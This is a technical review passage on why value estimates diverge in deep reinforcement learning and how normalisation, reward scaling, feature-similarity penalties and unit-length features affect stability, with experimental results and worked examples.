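Yue and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation oscillates because the value network and the target network share their statistics, even though one receives recorded actions and the other receives the policy's. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) reports results consistent with this. The experiment changed only how batch normalisation gets its statistics while the value network scores actions for the policy update. Using statistics from the current batch greatly raised the mean and variance of the errors in the value estimates, and performance dropped sharply. Learning was stable and beat the baseline when the value network used stored averages, as networks normally do after training. Layer normalisation needs neither kind of statistics because it normalises each input separately.

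A bounded value is not enough for good performance. In one of the two large mazes, the score also depended on which of the three hidden layers were normalised, which the theory doesn't predict. The agent scored 0 with only the first layer normalised, even though this already produces a plateau along every ray. It scored 17.8 with only the last layer normalised, which is all the ceiling requires, and 72.7 with all three. In the other maze, every arrangement scored between 60 and 77. Learned gains and shifts made almost no difference in either maze.

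#### Scarce data

Layer normalisation helped most where data was thin. Yue and colleagues cut nine locomotion datasets to 1% of their transitions. Values diverged on these reduced datasets, and the standard offline methods scored only about 50 to 150 in total, on a scale where 100 per dataset is roughly expert level. Layer normalisation raised CQL from about 50 to 300, and TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the recorded actions, from 70 to 228. It made little difference on the full datasets. Even 300 is far from the expert total of roughly 900, so normalisation prevented the collapse but did not make up for the missing data.

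On six AntMaze datasets, diffusion Q-learning averaged 73.1 with layer normalisation and 29.6 without it. Showing the policy more transitions from successful runs raised the normalised average to 80.8. The normalised runs also gave a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and the size of the reward affects results in these mazes.

Layer normalisation can work better than a stronger constraint on the policy, as results from one of the large mazes show. When the constraint pulled the policy only weakly towards the recorded actions, the agent without normalisation reached a decent score before its values diverged and the score fell to zero. A strong constraint kept the values stable, but the agent copied the mediocre recordings and never got through the maze. Layer normalisation kept the values stable under the weak constraint, so the policy could improve on the recordings.

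Jelley, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, independently found that applying layer normalisation to both the policy and value networks made offline training faster and more stable on locomotion tasks. It was not enough on a harder problem, in which a simulated hand with 24 joints learns from 25 human demonstrations. Policies that had first learned to imitate the demonstrations often collapsed soon after TD training began. On the pen-turning task, plain imitation scored 68, while EDAC, which relies on the lowest estimate from several value networks, scored 9 even with layer normalisation. Adding an imitation term and supervised pre-training to EDAC raised its score to 72.

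### A plateau can still be too high

A plateau limits how wrong a distant value can be, but it may not change what the agent chooses. The agent chooses by comparing values, and a curve that levels off can still be highest at its far end. In the three-unit example, an agent that picks x between 0 and 10 to maximise the value picks 10 with or without normalisation.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* shows the same thing in trained networks. The researchers repeated their offline SARSA experiment with layer normalisation and again looked for the actions that maximise the learned value. On Hopper, these actions had 0.94 of the greatest possible length, compared with 0.95 without layer normalisation. The ratios for the simulated hand and the two ant mazes, 0.98 to 0.99, didn't change.

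The permitted actions lie at most a few units from the data, so an agent may reach the limit of the action range long before the curve flattens. A state can lie a hundred units away, where linear extrapolation would be far more wrong than a plateau. Normalisation should therefore reduce the error more at distant states than at unfamiliar actions. It doesn't help with unvisited states that the network can't tell apart from visited ones, such as room E in the corridor when the network ignores the second coordinate.

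### Larger rewards and a penalty far outside the range

The same paper proposes PARS, an algorithm designed to make values decrease outside the data. It adds two things to TD3+BC with layer normalisation. The first multiplies every reward by a constant c, which ranges from 5 in some locomotion tasks to 10,000 in some mazes. This multiplies all true values by c and leaves the best policy the same.

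The argument for larger rewards assumes a new network, whose outputs are near zero, and positive targets. Updates raise the values of recorded actions, and raise those of other actions only as far as the kernel links the two. If larger rewards weaken the link, the other actions stay near zero and look worse than the recorded ones. The researchers use an analogy to motivate the idea that larger rewards weaken the link. If five flat steps approximate the line y = x between 0 and 1, the error can reach 0.2. For y = 5x it can reach 1, so the same accuracy takes more steps. They suggest that, similarly, a network with larger targets must distinguish its inputs more finely. Without normalisation it could instead reach those targets by scaling up its internal signals, but normalisation fixes their length.

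The analogy is weaker support than the experiments, because a normalised network can still multiply its output weights by c, which reproduces the scaled function exactly with the old features. Scaling doesn't change what the features need to represent, so if it helps, it must do so by changing the course of training.

#### The toy regression

In their version of the cone regression, the researchers multiplied the target by a factor between 1 and 100, fitted a three-layer network with 256 units per layer, and examined its predictions on the square from −1 to 1. Without normalisation, the predictions outside the disc were far too high for their purpose at every factor. With normalisation and a factor of 1, the predictions rose less but were still higher outside the disc than inside. As the factor increased, the predictions outside dropped relative to those inside. On a wider square, from −5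 to 5, most of the outside predictions were close to zero at the larger factors.

Kernel maps for the normalised network support the proposed mechanism. At a factor of 1, the gradient at a point on the edge of the disc was very similar to gradients outside the disc. At a factor of 100, they were less similar, so an update at the edge changed the outside predictions less.

In value networks with layer normalisation for three AntMaze datasets, 91% to 94% of the units were *dormant* (they output zero) at a reward scale of 1, compared with 54% to 58% at a scale of 100. A reward of 1 at the end of a long maze leaves most values close to zero, and a network can fit those with very few active units.

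#### Actions that no agent can take

PARS also trains the network on impossible actions. It samples actions whose every coordinate is at least 100 or 1,000 times the permitted limit, pairs them with recorded states, and fits their value to c·r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. No policy can have a lower value. A wide gap between the permitted range and the penalised actions keeps the penalty from distorting values inside the range.

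Such remote examples can have an influence because of the plateau. When an action is a thousand times the permitted limit, the normalised layer responds almost entirely to the action's direction rather than the state. The penalty therefore lowers the plateau in the sampled directions, which point roughly towards the corners of the action range, where the maximising actions had gathered. The curve has to turn down somewhere beyond the data to reach this lower plateau.

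PARS performed worse when the penalised actions were close to the permitted range. Its performance also depended on the penalty weight. On a medium-sized maze, it scored 72.5 with a weight of 0.0001, about 92 with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and 40.5 with a weight of 1, where the penalty interfered with ordinary TD training.

#### Which part helps?

In tests that removed parts of PARS in turn, scores with normalisation generally rose as the reward scale increased. The penalty on impossible actions also helped, though less at larger scales, and combining it with normalisation worked best. Across eight AntMaze datasets, PARS averaged 81.6, while the best of ten earlier methods averaged 60.6. These scores also reflect an ensemble of four value networks, a mild imitation term and some tuning for each dataset.

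A test with implicit Q-learning, which never uses the values of unrecorded actions in its targets or its policy training, complicates the explanation.

| AntMaze dataset | Implicit Q-learning | With normalisation and larger rewards | With the penalty as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, varied starts | 66.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 |
| Large maze | 45.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Very large maze | 13.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |

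The penalty added nothing here, as expected. Normalisation and larger rewards helped a lot, even though inflated values at unrecorded actions were very unlikely to be the problem. The researchers suggest that a network with more active units also estimates recorded values better. Some of the improvement in PARS probably comes from these better estimates, so we can't tell from its scores alone how much it reduced false values outside the data.

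The argument for larger rewards holds only when the targets are positive, as the researchers acknowledge. With negative rewards, unfamiliar actions whose values stay near zero are already overvalued, and scaling up the rewards widens the gap between them and familiar actions. The proposed remedy is to shift the rewards until they are positive overall, but this can change the task if episodes vary in length.

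The penalty on impossible actions is hard to apply to states. A motor's limits are known in advance, so anyone can generate actions beyond them and label them worthless. But an unvisited state may be reachable, and may be better than every state in the data.

### Newer evidence

Kim and Sreenath (2026) use layer normalisation in *WOMBET*, a method for transferring a robot's experience from one task to another. They cite Ball and colleagues' ceiling, again with C = 1, as protection against exploding values at unfamiliar inputs. They also train several value networks and use the lowest estimate in each target. Their experiments vary how the method selects and mixes data but always use layer normalisation, so they don't show what it contributes.

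*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) isolates the effect in agents that learn online. It trained soft actor-critic, another standard actor-critic method, on the Walker2d robot with four updates per step of experience. It ran each of 32 random seeds twice, once with a plain value network and once with layer normalisation after every hidden layer. A warning rule for diverging values flagged 17 of the plain runs and none of the normalised ones. With normalisation, the size of the value estimates grew more slowly in 31 of the 32 pairs, and almost no units ended up dormant.

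The normalised agents also performed worse. Among the pairs in which the rule flagged neither run, they ended with about a third of the plain agents' return. Yue and colleagues found no such drop in their online test on Hopper and Walker, where a normalised soft actor-critic without a delayed target network matched the standard version, which has one. The newer runs had a short budget of 80,000 steps, so slower learning may explain part of the gap. Value estimates start near zero, and a network that resists runaway growth may take longer to reach the correct values.

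## Does controlling feature length or similarity stop the problem?

Layer normalisation limits the length of the feature vectors, changes their directions by subtracting the mean, and alters how far each update moves the weights, so we can't tell from its success in offline training which of these effects matters. An intervention that only shortens the features, or only makes them less alike, is more informative. If it keeps value estimates sensible, then long or similar features were part of the cause.

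### A penalty on similar features

Kumar and colleagues designed a penalty to cancel the term that, in their theory, makes noisy TD training favour large dot products between consecutive features. Their method, DR3, adds

$$c_0\sum_i\phi(s_i,a_i)\cdot\phi(s_i',a_i')$$

to the training loss, where c₀ sets the strength. The theory calls for dot products between full gradients, but those require a separate gradient for every example. The penalty keeps only the output weights' share, which is the feature dot product.

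They added it to CQL and REM on 17 Atari games. The normalised scores below are averages over whole training runs of 6.5 or 12.5 million updates, so a run that peaks early and then collapses gets a low score.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL with penalty | REM | REM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of a DQN agent's experience | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
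| First 10%, mostly weaker play | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

Agents with the penalty still declined from their peaks, but less than agents without it. In the test that started from a good Asterix network, the penalty kept CQL's score at about 4,300, compared with 2,000 without it.

Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on AntMaze for 3 million updates, compared with 1 million in earlier work, and at three times the usual learning rate. In the two large mazes, CQL scored 0.3 and 0 without the penalty, and 26 and 28 with it. The penalty raised the score from 16 to 71 in one medium maze, but only from 87 to 90 in the simplest maze. They chose these conditions to bring out CQL's decline, so the gains may be smaller in an ordinary run.

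The reason the penalty works is less clear. It improved REM's scores while lowering its effective rank, so a higher rank isn't the explanation. The experiments also don't separate the effect of feature length from that of direction. On Atari, the penalty reduced both the cosine similarity and the dot products. On the Hopper robot, the cosine similarity was already falling without the penalty. Adding the penalty still reduced the dot products and steadied the scores, so length probably matters there.

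The penalty can shrink a dot product by changing the features at either the recorded pair or the next pair. With 5% of the data, REM scored 25.9 without the penalty and 60.2 with it. When the penalty acted directly only on the recorded pair's features, REM scored 55.5, so most of the improvement didn't require the penalty to act directly on the next pair's features.

A network can also lower the penalty without becoming more stable. Halving every feature vector and doubling the output weights cuts the penalty to a quarter, but doesn't change the values or whether the features meet the condition in Proposition 3.2.

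### A case where the penalty didn't help

Yue and colleagues added the DR3 penalty to diffusion Q-learning, the method that layer normalisation had fixed on AntMaze. They searched thoroughly for a good coefficient but found no substantive gain in stability or performance. They don't explain the failure, but two properties of the penalty might.

One limitation is that the penalty compares each recorded pair only with its own successor. Suppose two transitions have reward 0. The first leads from features (1, 0) to (0, 2), and the second from (0, 1) to (2, 0). Each pair's features are perpendicular to its successor's, so the penalty is zero. With w = (1, 1) and γ = 0.9, both estimates are 1 and both targets are 1.8. A step of size 0.1 on both transitions raises both weights to 1.08, the same 8% growth as in the one-weight example, and each transition's update raises the other's target.

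The penalty also loses influence as values diverge. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its values by 8 and its features by 4. The squared TD errors then grow about 64-fold but the feature dot products only 16-fold, so a coefficient that works at first can become too weak as values diverge. The penalty did help CQL on AntMaze, but CQL already keeps the values of unfamiliar actions down, which diffusion Q-learning doesn't do.

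### Separating every pair of features

On a real robot, DR3 did better than layer normalisation. Chan, Leung and Bergstra (2024), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Image-Based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations*, trained an arm with a vacuum gripper to lift a bag of rice out of a bin, using camera images, the arm's own pose and speed, and the vacuum pressure. Their algorithm, Simplified Q, adds a broader penalty to CQL:

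$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s,a_u)\cdot\phi(s',a'_\pi))^2\big]$$

Here s and s′ are two states drawn independently from the data, a_u is a uniformly random action, a′_π is the policy's action at s′, and β sets the penalty's strength. In the two-transition example, this penalty would include the dot product between one recorded pair and the other's successor, which is 2.

Chan and colleagues reason that a target network and less similar features both serve to stop an update at one pair from disturbing the target of another. They therefore removed the target network, which halved the number of parameters. If every recorded pair had features perpendicular to those of every next pair, updates to the output weights couldn't move the targets, so those weights couldn't drive self-excitation.

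Perfect separation is impossible when there are more state-action pairs than features. It would also be undesirable because the output weights would act like a table, so a false value at an action missing from the data wouldn't grow but would never be corrected either.

Each agent first trained on 50 successful human demonstrations and then attempted 50 grasps. Simplified Q succeeded in 24% and DR3 in 16%. Three agents without a feature penalty never succeeded: soft actor-critic (SAC), SAC with layer normalisation, and CrossQ, a variant of SAC with batch normalisation and no target network. Plain imitation did best, with 34%. The reinforcement learning agents then practised online. After 200 attempts, or about 20 minutes of robot time, Simplified Q reached nearly 70%. A version that also trained its image encoder passed 90% within 800 attempts. DR3 improved too, but its results varied much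 more between the three runs.

The researchers also checked 512 state-action pairs from random movements, which probably took the arm to places the demonstrations didn't cover. The feature dot products were much smaller with Simplified Q than with SAC or CrossQ. Simplified Q's value estimates stayed below the highest possible return throughout 200 online attempts. CrossQ's estimates had already diverged after offline training, and SAC's diverged soon after online training began. This is one of the few measurements of values away from the data, although an estimate below the maximum can still be too high for a particular state.

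Results on simulated tasks were more mixed. On one set of can-moving demonstrations, replacing CQL's target network with the penalty raised the success rate from 37% to 87%. On a lifting task, the same change lowered the rate from 95% to 79%, apparently because one of three runs diverged early. All runs succeeded with a wider network, but the penalty doesn't guarantee stability, even alongside CQL.

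### Many updates on little data

Agents can learn from less experience if they make more updates per step, but beyond some point they often stop learning. Hussing and colleagues began looking at feature length while studying this failure. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues had blamed overfitting to early experience and proposed resetting the network periodically. An overfitted value network should be accurate on its training data and inaccurate elsewhere, so Hussing and colleagues checked the values on the training data.

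The simulated finger experiment described earlier repeated Nikishin and colleagues' *priming* test. A SAC agent made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on its first 1,000 transitions and then resumed ordinary training. More priming produced larger values and worse returns. The values diverged even at the recorded pairs, so the network had failed to fit its data rather than overfitted it.

Most agents could still learn afterwards, but they first had to unlearn the inflated values, which took many new samples. In the worst cases, the effective rank of the features fell so far that the agent got stuck.

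SAC already uses the lower of two value estimates in its targets, which is the standard remedy for overestimation, but its values still diverged. Hussing and colleagues suspected that the divergence began with overvalued unfamiliar actions. Keeping the policy close to recorded actions partly worked, which supports this. Weight decay and dropout also reduced the divergence somewhat. Agents with dropout recovered much of their final return, while those with weight decay never performed very well. Dropout did considerably worse in a repeat with ELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU.

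Values also diverged in ordinary training, on a running task for a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per step. This happened at different times in different runs, not only at the start. Hussing and colleagues conclude that coverage of states and actions probably matters more than the amount of experience.

#### The optimiser's part

Adam's step is proportional to a running average of the gradient (the *first moment*) divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient (the *second moment*). Even tiny steady gradients therefore produce full-sized steps, which may be why tasks with small, uninformative early rewards were the most prone to divergence.

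To find out which of Adam's two moment estimates mattered, Hussing and colleagues primed networks with two other optimisers. The divergence almost disappeared with SGD with momentum, which uses only the first moment. It was even larger than with Adam when they used RMSProp, which uses only the second.

This could happen when the gradient jumps suddenly. If a steady gradient of 1 becomes 100, the second moment rises to about 11 with the researchers' settings for Adam, and its square root rises to 3.3. RMSProp divides the new gradient by this root, so its step is 30 times the usual size. Adam divides its first moment by the same root, and the first moment has only risen to 10.9, so Adam's step is 3.3 times the usual size.

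The result does not necessarily contradict the growth laws of Yue and colleagues, in which values blow up faster under SGD than under Adam. Those laws apply only after self-excitation has begun, and the time to a crash under SGD grows as the step size or the initial error shrinks, so a slow SGD run can end before the crash. Hussing and colleagues acknowledge that learning without modern optimisers can be prohibitively slow, so part of the apparent stability may be due to slower training. The comparison also used ELU units, because the policy network diverged under SGD with ReLU.

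### Features of length one

Their remedy divides each feature vector of the value network by its own length:

$$\hat\phi(s,a)=\frac{\phi(s,a)}{\|\phi(s,a)\|}$$

Only the output weights can then set the scale of the values. With this change, the agent began learning immediately, even after 100,000 priming updates. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, and an episode has 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the average value should be roughly a tenth of the total return, and the estimates were about that size. The hidden layers had smaller weights than those in the standard network, and much of the total weight was in the last layer.

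#### What the fixed length rules out

Unit-length features can never meet the non-convergence condition of Proposition 3.2, Σφ·φ′ ≥ (1/γ)Σ‖φ‖². With N transitions, the left side is a sum of N cosines and can't exceed N, while the right side is N/γ, which is larger than N because γ < 1. The same argument works for any other fixed length.

But training can diverge without meeting this condition. Suppose there are two transitions with reward 0, and all four feature vectors have length 1:

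| Transition | Features of the recorded pair | Features of the next pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |

If w = (1, −1), the estimates at the recorded pairs are 0.2 and −0.2, and those at the next pairs are 1 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the targets are 0.9 and −0.9, so the TD errors are 0.7 and −0.7. A step of size 0.1 on both transitions changes w by 0.1 × 0.7 × [(0.8, 0.6) − (0.6, 0.8)] = (0.014, −0.014). Both weights grow in magnitude by 1.4% at this and every later update, so the values double about every 50 updates, one towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity.

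The dot products add up to 1.6, well below the 2.22 that the condition requires. Training diverges because the network barely distinguishes the recorded pairs but sharply distinguishes their successors. Fixing the length of the features doesn't prevent divergence, because their directions alone are enough to cause it.

#### Tests in ordinary training

On 15 simulated control tasks, agents with unit-length features and 8 updates per step performed about as well as standard agents with periodic resets and 32 updates per step. Raising the number of updates from 8 to 32 made the agents with unit-length features perform slightly worse. Resetting only their policy network recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance, so the value network wasn't the only cause.

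The most striking gains were on simulated dog tasks, where standard SAC with resets did no better than random actions. With unit-length features, SAC performed very well with one update per step. With 8 updates per step and resets, it matched TD-MPC2, a strong method that plans with a learned model.

Fixing feature length also doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing high estimates. Replacing SAC's two value estimates with one helped a hopping robot learn better, because taking the lower of the two had apparently made the estimates too low, but it made learning unstable in some other environments. The researchers conclude that the statistical bias and the divergence that optimisation causes are probably separate problems.

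### Limiting the weights as well

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to every layer. Its network, SimbaV2, builds on Simba, which already used layer normalisation and weight decay. SimbaV2 scales the features in each block to length 1 and rescales the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. It does not constrain its small learned scaling factors.

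On hard tasks with dogs and humanoids, the feature, parameter and gradient norms in Simba's value network fluctuated widely and diverged between the early and final layers, while those in SimbaV2 stayed stable. Lee and colleagues also tracked the *effective learning rate*, which is the gradient norm divided by the parameter norm. It rose in Simba's early layers and fell in its final ones, but stayed steady in SimbaV2.

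SimbaV2 averaged a normalised score of 0.892 over 57 control tasks with 2 updates per step, compared with 0.780 for Simba. With more updates, the scores rose to 0.911 and 0.818. On the hard humanoid tasks, the two networks performed similarly at 0.3 million parameters, but only SimbaV2 kept improving as the value network grew to 17.8 million. Periodic resets helped Simba and slightly hurt SimbaV2.

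SimbaV2 also appends a constant, 3 by default, to each standardised observation and then scales the result to length 1. An observation with a single reading of 1 becomes (0.32, 0.95), 10 becomes (0.96, 0.29), and 100 becomes (1.00, 0.03). Readings above 100 hardly change the network's input any further, so its output levels off at distant states. Without this scaling, the average score fell to 0.809. The drop could reflect worse values at unusual states or, equally, harder optimisation at familiar ones.

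Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization*, tested CrossQ with more than one update per step. CrossQ's parameter norm grew much faster than SAC's, and faster still with more updates. Poor runs often had large, fluctuating errors in their value estimates. The researchers didn't measure feature norms.

In a layer followed by batch normalisation, multiplying the weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by 10. A plain gradient step is then a tenth as long, while the weights are ten times as long, so the relative change is a hundredth as large. Weight growth therefore lowers the effective learning rate. Weight normalisation prevents that growth. Palenicek and colleagues argue that it keeps the effective learning rate constant, but they support the method with returns and don't plot that rate.

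With weight normalisation, CrossQ's performance across 15 tasks improved steadily as the number of updates per step rose from 1 to 10. At 10 updates, it beat SAC with 32 updates and resets, and was competitive with BRO, a more complex method that also uses resets. It remained weak on two tasks, a hopping robot and a pendulum with sparse rewards.

### Why does performance improve?

Limiting feature lengths could help by reducing spurious value or by keeping effective learning rates steady. It could also improve *conditioning*, which is how evenly the loss curves in different directions, because features of very different lengths can make the curvature uneven. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent is stable only with a step size below 0.02, so the error in the flatter direction shrinks by less than 2% per update.

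The priming experiment is the clearest evidence that limiting feature length reduces spurious value, because unit-length features corrected the estimates on a fixed dataset. In the optimiser comparison, however, SGD with momentum nearly removed the divergence without any limit on feature length. Long features therefore cause problems partly through the size of the updates.

Experiments with SimbaV2 largely separate runaway values from the other explanations. SimbaV2's value network predicts probabilities for a fixed range of returns and uses them to calculate an average return, so no estimate can leave that range. When Lee and colleagues kept this design and the reward scaling but removed the hyperspherical normalisation, the agent did not benefit from more updates. Unlimited values can't explain this failure, although estimates within the range may still have been too high. When they kept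 the normalisation but replaced the probabilities with an ordinary value estimate trained with squared error, the score fell from 0.892 to 0.846, still well above Simba's 0.780. Normalisation must therefore do more than stop values from running away.

A steadier effective learning rate may account for part of the rest. In most networks, growing weights gradually reduce the effective rate, but SimbaV2's weights can't grow, so it needs an explicit reduction in the learning rate. Without one, its score fell to 0.863, which shows that the rate matters but that a constant rate isn't ideal.

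None of these experiments isolates the effect of conditioning. An experiment could do so by setting the learning rate of each layer in an unnormalised network to match the effective rate of the same layer in a normalised one. If the normalised network still learned faster while both networks' value estimates were equally accurate, better conditioning would be the likely reason.
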